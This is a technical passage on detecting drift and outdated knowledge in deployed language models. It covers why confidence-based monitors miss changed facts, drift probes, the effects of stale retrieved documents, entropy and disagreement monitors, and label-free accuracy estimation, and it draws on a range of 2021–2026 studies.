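A cutoff also applies to the date of an event, even if someone asks about it later. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested models on fact-checking claims, and Llama 3.1 8B was right on 63% of claims made before its cutoff and 69% of those made after it. The paper points out that a new claim may be about an old event.

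### Why monitoring scores cannot detect a changed fact

Confidence scores cannot reflect a new refund policy if the questions and the model stay the same. A short proof extends this to any monitor that uses only the questions, answers and scores.

Let X be a question, Y its correct answer and U the random numbers that the system uses for sampling. For each question, the monitor records the question, the model's answer and the confidence score. Together these make up a record

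R = g(X, U)

where g is the fixed model and scoring method. Now let the correct answers change, so that P(Y | X) is different, while the questions still follow the same distribution P(X). Y does not appear in g, so R has the same distribution before and after the change. If the questions in a whole week have the same joint distribution as before, so do all the week's records. An alarm depends only on those records, and therefore

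P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm before the change)

A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks has a 5% chance of raising an alarm in the week after the policy changes. Neither more traffic nor a better statistic increases that chance. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a closely related result for models that rank company shares. Researchers who study data streams call concept shift "real drift" and covariate shift "virtual drift", as *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) explains.

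Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested a version of this case on 1.37 million loans. Altering only the outcomes did not change the readings of any of the four monitors, including those for prediction entropy and confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar test in which fraud cases were relabelled until the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%, and the monitor detected nothing in any of five periods. Neither test could have come out differently, since the monitors did not take the outcomes as input. The tests confirm that the software works as described, but the general claim rests on the proof.

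The proof holds only under certain conditions, so a company can detect the change by arranging for one of them not to hold. The most direct way is to obtain labels, for example by having staff check a sample of answers against current policy. The company can also use information from outside the model about when facts change. It knows the day its own refund policy changes, so it can withdraw or correct the affected answers without any statistics.

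The questions may change along with the answers. Customers who have read about the new policy might ask, "Is it true that I only have 14 days?" *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that detectors without labels depend on questions and answers changing together. That assumption is often reasonable for a well-publicised change, but not for one in the small print. Even when the questions change, the monitor detects only that something is new, not which answers are wrong.

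Good calibration results do not solve this problem either. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

### Outdated answers and invented ones

A model can be outdated because it learned an answer that was once correct and keeps repeating it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tests how common this is with 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. The questions were built from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and stopped being true. The facts concern who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?"

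Six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024 were asked the questions. The table gives counts of three kinds of wrong answer about facts that had changed since the model's cutoff.

| Model | Already outdated at the cutoff | Right at the cutoff, since replaced | Not in the recorded history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 190 | 165 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 46 | 395 |
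| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 81 | 332 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 19 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71 | 56 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 | 29 | 187 |

Across the six models, 72% of these answers matched nobody in the fact's history, so the models had apparently invented them. Some may instead reflect gaps in Wikidata or names that the matching software missed. Only about one in eight was the expected kind of error, an answer that was correct at the model's training cutoff. More than half of the outdated answers were already out of date at the cutoff, such as a coach who had left a club years earlier.

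Almost half of Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers in the table were outdated, compared with 14% of Qwen2.5 7B's. All the questions are about people or organisations in changing roles, and many of the roles are obscure, which probably leads models to invent answers. Questions about a company's own policies could produce a different proportion of outdated answers.

### Predicting which facts have changed

Elbadry and colleagues then trained a probe to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. This drift probe takes the model's hidden state h at the start of its answer and computes

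p = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The labels come from the dated Wikidata histories. All questions about a given fact went into either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not memorise the answer for a test fact.

The drift probe's AUROC for separating changed facts from unchanged ones was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to chance, but those methods did not use labels for changed facts. When Elbadry and colleagues trained a different type of classifier on the same labels as the probe, it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the probe. Most of the probe's advantage therefore comes from the labels.

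A probe could do well just by checking whether the year in the question is later than the cutoff, since a question about 2015 cannot have an answer that changed after a 2023 cutoff. With all years included, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. Elbadry and colleagues therefore used only years after the cutoff for the figures of 0.80 to 0.93. The year may still help the probe, since more can change in three years than in one, but it is unlikely to explain much because removing time words from the questions lowered the average AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.881.

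They also compared the probe with a baseline that does not use the model at all. It takes the number of times per year that a fact changed before the cutoff, ρ, and estimates the chance of a further change by the year in the question, t:

s = 1 − exp(−ρ × (t − cutoff))

If a company changed its refund window twice in the eight years before the training cutoff, its rate of change, ρ, is 0.25 per year. Two years after the cutoff, the estimated probability that the window has changed again, s, is 1 − exp(−0.25 × 2), or 39%. This estimate of volatility beat every method based on correctness or uncertainty.

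To test how useful the signals are in practice, Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that can check 20% of its answers against Wikidata. The last column shows the share of outdated answers that the system would find using each signal.

| Signal | AUROC for changed facts | Outdated answers found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 24% |
| Token entropy (first token in the checking test) | 0.53 | 45% |
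| Volatility baseline | 0.71 | 49% |
| Drift probe | 0.87 | 63% |

The baseline's AUROC covers only the 92% of questions about facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. On those questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.905.

Token entropy looks useless in one column and fairly good in the other for two reasons. First, the AUROC covers all changed facts, including those for which the model invented an answer, while the checking test counts only outdated answers. Second, the AUROC uses the whole ranking, while the checking test uses only the top fifth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are outdated, and that 50 of these have higher entropy than all 900 others and 50 have lower. The AUROC would be 0.5, because an outdated answer would rank above a random other answer half the time, but checking the 200 answers with the highest entropy would find 50 of the 100 outdated ones.

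In the real results, on average, 45% of the answers that were already outdated at the cutoff had entropy above the 80th percentile, but 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer. A company that uses entropy to choose which answers to check will find many outdated ones but consistently miss those the model gave most confidently.

### What the probe can and cannot detect

The drift probe is consistent with the proof because its training labels come from time-stamped knowledge outside the model. The probe learns what changed facts have in common and applies this to facts outside its training set. The model's hidden states cannot contain the news that a coach left after the cutoff, but they may contain information that suggests a departure is likely, such as how long the coach had been there or how often the club changes coaches.

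The probe's score for a given question is therefore the same before and after the relevant fact changes. A company can use the score to decide which answers to check, but not to detect when one of them becomes wrong.

Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether the probe just measures uncertainty. They removed from the hidden states the ten directions that best predicted correctness and, in a separate test, the ten that best predicted uncertainty. Probes retrained after each removal differed from the original by at most 0.006 in AUROC. The information about change therefore seems to be separate from correctness and uncertainty, at least in these models, and a better uncertainty score would not necessarily capture it.

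In another test, two models with different training cutoffs received the same questions about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score at least 97.5% of the time. This suggests that the score depends on what the model learned in training and not just on the topic, but the difference could also come from the probes, because each model had its own, trained on its own labels.

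The probe is weakest on facts with no recorded change before the cutoff and on facts that a large collection of web text rarely mentions alongside a date. For the first group, its AUROC fell to 0.777, and it found 48% of outdated answers in the checking test, barely more than the 44% for token entropy. A support assistant might most need the probe for such facts. A telephone company's refund policy, for example, may well be both stable for years and rarely discussed online.

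Uncertainty about the cutoff reduced performance less. In an extended dataset with 18 types of fact, the average AUROC was 0.882 with the stated cutoff and 0.840 when Elbadry and colleagues allowed for an error of a year in either direction and discarded training facts whose labels then became ambiguous. The method needs access to hidden states, so a company can't use it on models it reaches only through a provider's interface. A log of policy changes would be cheaper and more accurate for the facts the company controls.

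### Questions about a particular date

A model that has learned every price the Basic plan has had can still give the wrong one if it does not connect each price with its date. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested this connection on 2,003 past facts by comparing the probability a model gives an answer under a correct date and under an incorrect one. For example, "Barack Obama" should be a more probable answer to "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than to the same question about 1998.

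Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the 18 models, favoured the right date in 83% of comparisons. But Gemma 2 27B, which had the highest share of facts with no mistakes, got every comparison right for only 6% of facts. This is a strict test, because each fact came with about 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones. Still, it gives a reason to distrust a score based on the answer's probability when a question names a date, because a name that is right for a different year may pass the threshold.

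In a conversation, the date a question refers to may appear only in an earlier turn. A customer might ask what the Basic plan cost in 2023 and then "How long was the contract?", still meaning 2023. Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, built about 1.47 million short conversations of this kind from Wikidata and measured how often models gave the present-day answer when the right answer for the date was different. The table shows this rate for three kinds of conversation history.

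| Model | Correct earlier answers | Model's own earlier answers | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 16.3% | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.7% | 25.4% | 32.8% |

Without the earlier turns, a follow-up question often has no date, and the present-day answer is then a sensible guess, so the last column is more of a baseline than an error rate. Seeing the earlier turns lowered the rate for ChatGPT-4 and Gemini but did not remove the problem. Qwen and DeepSeek had low rates, but they also gave fewer right answers overall, and a model cannot give a present-day answer by mistake if it does not know that answer. Their low rates therefore do not mean that they follow dates better.

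Errors also build up over a conversation. ChatGPT-4 got the final question right 52% of the time when the history contained correct earlier answers, and 35% of the time when it contained the model's own. With its own answers in the history, it got every question in a conversation right only 1.5% of the time. Some of that loss comes from wrong names carried forward rather than from the date.

Atri and colleagues did not measure confidence, but there is little reason to expect a low confidence score for a present-day answer, because it is a real fact that the model has learned. They found that models did well when the question restated the date, so a support system could add the date to each follow-up before the model answers and calibrate its confidence threshold on questions rewritten the same way.

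### Training models to abstain on dated questions

Another approach is to train the model to decline when a question about a specific period has no answer. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used TimeQA, a dataset that pairs each question with a long document. One question is who the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but she was not married in those years.

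Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, on worked examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning on its own answers. With the document supplied, the trained model gave exactly the right response to 43% of the easier questions and 36% of the harder ones, compared with 40% and 30% for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning led it to decline more of the unanswerable questions in the easier set, but fewer in the harder set.

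The reward may be part of the reason. A model earned up to 2 points for a right answer, 1 point for correctly declining and nothing for declining an answerable question. A wrong answer earned little or nothing but was not penalised. If the chance of a right answer is p, answering earns about 2p on average, while declining can earn at most 1 − p. A model that maximised this reward would answer whenever p exceeded one third, a threshold far too low for an operator who wants 95% of answers to be right.

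The share of unanswerable training questions also affected how often the model abstained. At 12.4%, it rarely abstained, and at 50%, it learned to abstain every time.

The models' training transferred poorly to other tasks. The table shows results on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about passages of text, after training on the easier TimeQA questions.

| Model and training | Unanswerable questions declined (of 1,531) | Answerable questions declined |
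|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, example answers | 1,052 | 665 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 193 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, example answers | 1,062 | 330 |

After reinforcement learning, the small model almost never declined to answer. Training on example answers led the larger model to decline many more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, no version declined more than 43 of 240 unanswerable questions. Training seems to have changed the models' general willingness to answer more than it taught them to recognise a missing answer.

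TimeQA also doesn't test whether a model notices that a learned fact is out of date, since the model can find the relevant dates in the document. A model can learn to decline questions about events after its cutoff, as Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did in the news test. But a question such as "How long is the refund window?" mentions no date or event, so nothing in it would prompt the model to abstain.

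### Retrieval and outdated documents

The usual remedy for outdated knowledge is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and puts the results in the prompt. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), web search raised DeepSeek R1's average score on multiple-choice questions dated after its cutoff from 0.57 to 0.76. It also raised the score on older questions from 0.67 to 0.82, so search helped with more than recent news.

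Retrieval also violates a condition of the proof, because the model's answers depend on documents that can change when the facts do. If the telephone company replaces its refund page, the assistant's answer should change from 30 days to 14 the same day. The fixed test questions described earlier would then show the change, which they could not do for a model answering from memory.

Giving a model documents to update its knowledge works only if the documents are current. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had been reversed. They took questions that a model answered correctly from memory, added a document with the old guidance and counted how often the model then answered wrongly.

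| Prompt | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated document, no instruction to follow it | 30% | 37% |
| Outdated document, with an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |

In the second row, the prompt included an instruction to prefer the document over prior knowledge, so many of these errors came from following that instruction. The first row is better evidence of how the models respond without that instruction, and they still lost about a third of their correct answers. When the document was up to date, the models accepted its answer in 97% to 100% of trials. Stronger models can also be misled, as one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

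A rough calculation shows why retrieval is riskier for a model that already knows a lot. Assume a model is right 98% of the time with a current document, and that an outdated one overturns 75% of its right answers and corrects none of its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time from memory gains from retrieval if fewer than about 46% of the documents are outdated. For a model that is right 95% of the time from memory, the limit is about 4%.

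Putting a date on each document had little effect by itself. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one from before the guidance changed and one from after, and the models' choice between the old and new answers hardly changed. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. A publication date does not show whether a document has been replaced, so a company should record an end date when it withdraws a policy and include that date in the prompt.

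Ranking search results by date as well as relevance can help keep old documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues found that this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. For example, an old page that was reformatted last week might outrank the current policy.

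## Entropy as a sign of drift

Most distribution shifts change the questions a model receives, and the model may then be less sure of its answers. Many monitors look for this with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. Entropy needs no labels, so a company can compute it as questions arrive. Ordinary traffic always contains some hard questions, so one high-entropy answer is weak evidence of drift. Drift monitors therefore compare the entropy of many recent answers with that of many earlier ones. Like other confidence scores, entropy cannot reveal that a fact has changed if the questions stay the same.

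### From one answer to a window of traffic

The simplest comparison uses averages:

ΔH = mean entropy in the recent window − mean entropy in the reference window

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) compares the latest 256 inputs with a reference set of 2,048 inputs from the start of deployment, when the system was working normally. Reference inputs should not come from the model's training data. Models are usually more confident on data they trained on, so ordinary traffic would look like drift from the first day (*Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, a guide to the DataEval software library).

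Average entropy can hide a large change. Suppose the telephone company's assistant answers a question when the entropy is 0.6 or lower. The table gives invented shares of questions at five entropy levels.

| Entropy | Reference window | Recent window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 25% |
| Mean entropy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share answered | 70% | 70% |

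Mean entropy and the share of questions answered are the same in both windows, but very confident and very uncertain answers have both become much more common. This could happen if the company launched a router with a name similar to an older router's. The model might answer some questions about the new router confidently, using facts about the old one, and give scattered answers to the rest.

Comparing the whole distributions reveals the change. DataEval suggests the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Here 10% of the reference questions and 25% of the recent ones have an entropy of 0.1 or lower, a gap of 0.15. With windows of 2,048 and 256 questions, chance alone produces a gap above 0.09 about 5% of the time.

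The share of questions that pass the answering threshold is still worth logging because it determines how much work goes to staff, but it describes only one point on the distribution.

### Which entropy to use

| Measure | What it needs | Extra cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Almost none | Rises when the model has more ways to word the same answer |
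| Entropy over answer options | A fixed list of answers and their probabilities | Almost none | Does not work for open questions |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers and a model to group them | About five times the compute for five samples, plus grouping | Expensive to run on all traffic |

Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about each next token. Services that provide token probabilities usually give them only for the most likely candidates, so the calculated entropy is slightly too low. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) puts the limit at about 20 candidates. The missing part seems to matter little, since Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, got similar results with the top 20 tokens and with the full vocabulary.

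When the model chooses from a list, the monitor can compute entropy over the options instead. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) also records the total probability the model gives to valid option labels. If that total is low, the model would probably have written something else, and the entropy over the options describes only a small part of its output distribution.

If a service hides token probabilities, the company can still estimate semantic entropy by sampling several answers to each question and counting how many agree. Drift monitoring requires fewer answers than abstention because it can score a sample of questions, whereas abstention requires a score for every question to decide whether to answer it. Sampling five answers to each of 256 questions a day takes 1,280 answers, regardless of traffic.

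The provider of a hosted model can also change the model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved very differently in June 2023 than in March, and nobody outside the provider knew when or how it had updated them. A stored reference window may therefore describe a model no longer in service. The fixed test questions described earlier can reveal such a change.

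For reasoning models, low entropy in the final reply can be misleading. Once a model has written "so the refund window is 30 days" in its reasoning, the "30" in its final reply is almost certain, whether or not the reasoning was right. The useful uncertainty is in the reasoning or in the differences between complete runs.

Even with the reasoning included, the result depends heavily on how the monitor summarises the token probabilities. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested several summaries for identifying wrong answers from GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model. On competition mathematics problems, total entropy over the response had an AUROC of 0.91, and mean entropy per token had 0.77. The average negative log-probability per token, a standard length-corrected score, had 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Total entropy grows with length, and models often write more on hard problems, so some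 of its advantage may come from length alone.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A change in entropy does not tell the company how many more answers are wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple way to estimate this, called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Score the model's answers to a labelled reference set, using the highest probability or negative entropy.
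2. Measure the accuracy on that set, and find the value t for which the share of scores above t equals the accuracy.
3. Score the new, unlabelled questions. The share above t is the estimated accuracy.

The support assistant would get 820 of its 1,000 reference questions right if it answered them all, so t is the value that 820 of their scores exceed. If only 740 of the next 1,000 scores exceed t, the estimated accuracy is 74%. The assistant uses a separate threshold to decide whether to answer a customer.

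Some wrong answers will score above t and some right ones below it. The estimate is correct as long as there are equally many of each, so ATC assumes that the two numbers remain equal after the shift. If confident errors become more common, the estimate will be too high.

ATC's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods on a range of mostly image benchmarks. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. One reason is that the same change in the questions can have different causes.

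Suppose 80% of customers' faults are loose cables and 20% are outages. Customers write "my internet is down" for 40% of cable faults and 80% of outages, which makes 48% of all messages. An assistant that always blames the cable is wrong 20% of the time. One week, 60% of messages use this wording. If a message with a given wording is still as likely as before to mean an outage, the error rate is now 23%. If customers still describe each kind of fault as they used to, outages must have risen to half of all faults, and the error rate is 50%. The messages and scores are the same in both cases, so a method that doesn't use labels has to give the same error estimate for both.

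Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested ATC and a more flexible method of their own on nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Their method uses a probe to predict whether each answer is right from several statistics of its token entropy, such as the maximum and the standard deviation. The average prediction is the estimated accuracy. They calibrated both methods on labelled answers from a few science and mathematics benchmarks, then estimated accuracy on the others.

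ATC had a median error of 8 percentage points when it used the highest token entropy in each answer and 15 points when it used the mean. The probe's error was 13 points overall, but 9 when its training data combined an easy benchmark with a very hard one. The choice of training data mattered more than the probe's design. With one training benchmark, the median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, and with four it was 6 to 16.

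An estimate with an error of 8 points can't distinguish an accuracy of 82% from one of 76%. The error may be smaller when a company compares two weeks of similar traffic, because that shift is much smaller than the shift between benchmarks.

These results are surprisingly good given how poorly token entropy separates individual correct answers from incorrect ones. In a comparison by *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), its average AUROC was only 0.646. Averaging over many questions cancels much of the noise, and in *Entropy Sentinel*, how well a probe ranked single answers barely predicted its error on a whole benchmark.

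Open conversation was harder. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained probes to predict the ratings that GPT-5.4 Mini gave to replies in real users' conversations. They divided the conversations into eleven categories and predicted each category's average rating with a probe trained on the other ten. The table compares six of the nine models.

| Model | Average error, science and mathematics | Correlation, science and mathematics | Correlation, conversation |
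|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 points | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 points | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 points | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 points | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 points | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 points | 0.98 | −0.22 |

Only four of the nine models had a correlation clearly above zero, and even those figures are imprecise because there were only eleven categories. Ministral 3 3B did as well as Llama on science and mathematics but had no useful signal in conversation. The best statistics also differed between benchmarks and conversation. Summed entropy was among the strongest on the benchmarks but had a correlation of only 0.14 with Phi's conversation ratings, where plain averages worked better. A company therefore has to test the method on its own model and kind of traffic, which requires labels. Another model produced the ratings, so a good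 correlation shows agreement with that model's judgement, including any biases.

### Entropy alongside other monitors

Few studies report what entropy detects in a system that also monitors other signals. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *DriftGuard*. They monitored a small classifier that flags toxic comments. In one test, they trained it on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset and ran it on comments from 2017. In the other, they trained it on a different set of comments and ran it on DynaHate, which contains hate speech people wrote to be difficult for classifiers. The table shows the change in each signal, with alarms in bold.

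| Signal | Needs human labels | Alarm threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new text | No | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Mean entropy, in bits | No | 0.03 | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Mean probability of toxicity | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.033** | Not available |
| Share of comments that are toxic and missed | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

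On DynaHate, where the classifier was right on only 56% of comments, entropy detected the failure. The text monitor stayed just below its threshold, but a slightly lower threshold would have caught the shift too. Xin, Cai and colleagues chose the thresholds as operating points and did not report how often each would raise a false alarm in ordinary traffic.

On Civil Comments, only the signals that needed human labels raised an alarm. This may be a mild silent failure. The share of missed toxic comments rises when the classifier gets worse or when more comments are toxic, and the classifier still caught 84.5% of toxic comments, close to the 85% target used to set its decision threshold. Entropy may have barely moved because the classifier had barely got worse, though the company running it would still care about the additional toxic comments.

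Lamaakal and colleagues combine entropy with other signals, including the distance between the model's internal representations of old and new inputs, and the change in calibration error once labels arrive. When they used only the distance between representations, the average delay before an alarm rose from 20 to 24 steps on images of tissue from different hospitals, and from 24 to 29 on pictures in different styles. The number of steps with an error rate above the 20% target rose from 0 to 3 on the tissue images and from 1 to 5 on the pictures.

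This supports using several signals, but it does not show how much entropy contributed, because the test removed the other signals along with it. Entropy could not have helped with their simulated concept shift, because they changed the labels and left the images unchanged. They also ran the full system on a stream of Amazon reviews, but tested separate signals only on images.

Some systems track relative entropy, which measures how far the input distribution has moved, not the model's uncertainty. *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026) tested retraining when relative entropy rose. This worked about as well as constant retraining on three data streams, but much worse on heart recordings, where the average loss was 0.32 compared with 0.13 for constant retraining. Shikhman attributes this to changes in how the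 recordings relate to their labels, which input monitoring can easily miss.

### Betting on each new score

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, updated the evidence for drift after every input instead of waiting for a full window. Their method converts each new entropy value into its rank u among the reference values, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Without drift, u averages 0.5. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money, chooses a bet ε between −2 and 2 before seeing u, and then multiplies the money by

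1 + ε(u − 0.5)

With ε = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a rank of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.8. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy has a positive expected profit, so a large sum is evidence of drift. Bar and colleagues also used the result to adjust image classifiers until their entropies resembled the reference again, which improved accuracy on corrupted images. Their method assumes the shift leaves the correct labels unchanged.

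The bet is on the average rank, so it would miss the change in the earlier example, where very low and very high entropies became more common by the same amount.

Later versions deal with two practical problems. With a limited reference sample, ranks may not average exactly 0.5 even without drift, and a gambler could profit from the difference. Shaer and colleagues prevent this by charging a small tax on every bet, but the gambler then loses money during long quiet periods and has to win it back after a shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) found that this method's typical delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal inputs.

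One betting method for detecting shifts divides the starting money among many imaginary gamblers who begin at different times, so that some still have their whole stake when the shift arrives. When a shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier betting methods. The tests used synthetic data and images, so its performance on the entropy of language models is still unknown.

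### When entropy misleads

Entropy can rise when nothing is wrong. If a developer tells the assistant to be friendly, a reply might begin with "Sure", "Of course" or "Happy to help". This raises token entropy at the first word, even if the answer is the same each time, such as "30 days". Semantic entropy largely avoids this problem because it measures variation in meaning rather than wording.

Decoding settings also affect entropy. In the earlier example of two options with raw scores one point apart, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 0.58 to 0.37, although the model still prefers the same answer. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining their probe whenever the prompt, answer format or decoding settings change. A simpler window monitor needs a new reference window after any of these changes.

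The direction in which entropy changes does not reliably show whether something is wrong. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned three small models on a series of tasks and compared them with the originals on a fixed set of inputs. Entropy rose by as much as 1.54 for Gemma but mostly fell for Qwen and Llama, though the outputs of all three differed greatly from those of the originals. An alarm that responds only to rising entropy would have missed much of this drift.

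Errors can also increase while entropy stays flat. DataEval warns that its test may miss drift when a model is confident and wrong, but it still recommends the test for concept shift. That recommendation makes sense only if the questions change along with the correct answers.

The table shows how the shifts described in earlier sections should affect entropy. Few studies of these shifts measured entropy itself, so some of the measured entries use a closely related score.

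| Change | Expected effect on entropy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customers reword a question | Little change on average, with a rise where the model depends on the wording | Reasoned from the mostly small losses of set coverage |
| A developer rewords the instructions | Anything from almost none to a large rise | Measured on confidence scores, for one model and two new templates |
| A new name replaces the old one in both question and evidence | None | Reasoned, since the renaming tests measured only accuracy |
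| Questions move to obscure entities | Rise | Measured on answer probability, which was lower for most errors about obscure subjects |
| Questions move to obscure facts about famous entities | Little or none, despite more errors | Reasoned from answer probability, which did not separate familiar associations from right answers |
| A document on an unfamiliar subject names a false entity | Little or none | Measured as agreement, with the false entity in 89% of repeated samples |
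| A fact changes while the questions and model stay the same | None | Reasoned (proof), and confirmed in a simulation with loan data |
| The model learned an answer that was already outdated | High for some answers and low for others | Measured on token entropy in six small models |

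## Disagreement as a sign of drift

Besides tracking entropy, a monitor can get a second answer to each question from another source and count how often the two answers differ. This disagreement rate needs no labels either, and a sample of traffic is enough to estimate it. The resources this takes, and what a rise in the rate means, depend on the source of the second answer.

| Source of the second answer | Extra cost | What a rise may mean |
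|---|---|---|
| The same model, sampled again | One more answer per monitored question | The model is less sure of its answers |
| A separately trained copy | Training and running the copy | The training data does not settle the new questions |
| A different model | Running that model and matching answers by meaning | Either model makes more errors, or their errors overlap less |
| An altered version of the question | Writing each version and answering it | Answers depend more on wording or irrelevant hints |

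If a question has only one right answer, two different answers cannot both be right, so the error rates of two sources add up to at least their disagreement rate. If the telephone company's assistant and a second model disagree on 30% of questions, at least one of them has an error rate of 15% or more. This lower bound holds after any kind of shift. A low disagreement rate does not limit the error rates, because the two sources can agree on any number of wrong answers.

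### When disagreement equals error

Sometimes disagreement can be used to estimate the error rate itself, not just this lower bound. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20%. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classifiers with different random starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images.

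The explanation is that the copies are well calibrated as a group. Take all the questions to which a share q of the copies answer "30 days" and the rest answer "14 days". Two random copies disagree if one gives the first answer and the other gives the second:

disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If the group is calibrated, "30 days" is the right answer to a share q of these questions. A random copy is then wrong in two cases. Either the right answer is "30 days" (probability q) and the copy says "14 days" (probability 1 − q), or the reverse:

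error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The two rates match at every value of q, so they also match over all questions. But suppose "30 days" is right for a different share, t. Disagreement does not change, and the error becomes

error = t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q

which exceeds disagreement by (q − t)(2q − 1). With q and t both at 0.9, disagreement and error are both 18%. If a shift lowers t to 0.6 while the copies keep answering as before, disagreement stays at 18% and the error rises to 42%. This is a silent failure, with disagreement in place of the confidence score.

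Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers on one style of picture and tested them on others. For classifiers pretrained on a large photo collection, the equality roughly held in all but three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. An operator would need labels to identify the exceptions.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular for this reason. They show that expected disagreement is the error rate that the group predicts for itself, which is a kind of average confidence and can be wrong in the same way. They also find that a group's calibration gets worse as its members disagree more, so the estimate is least reliable when the monitor shows a problem.

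### Agreement-on-the-line

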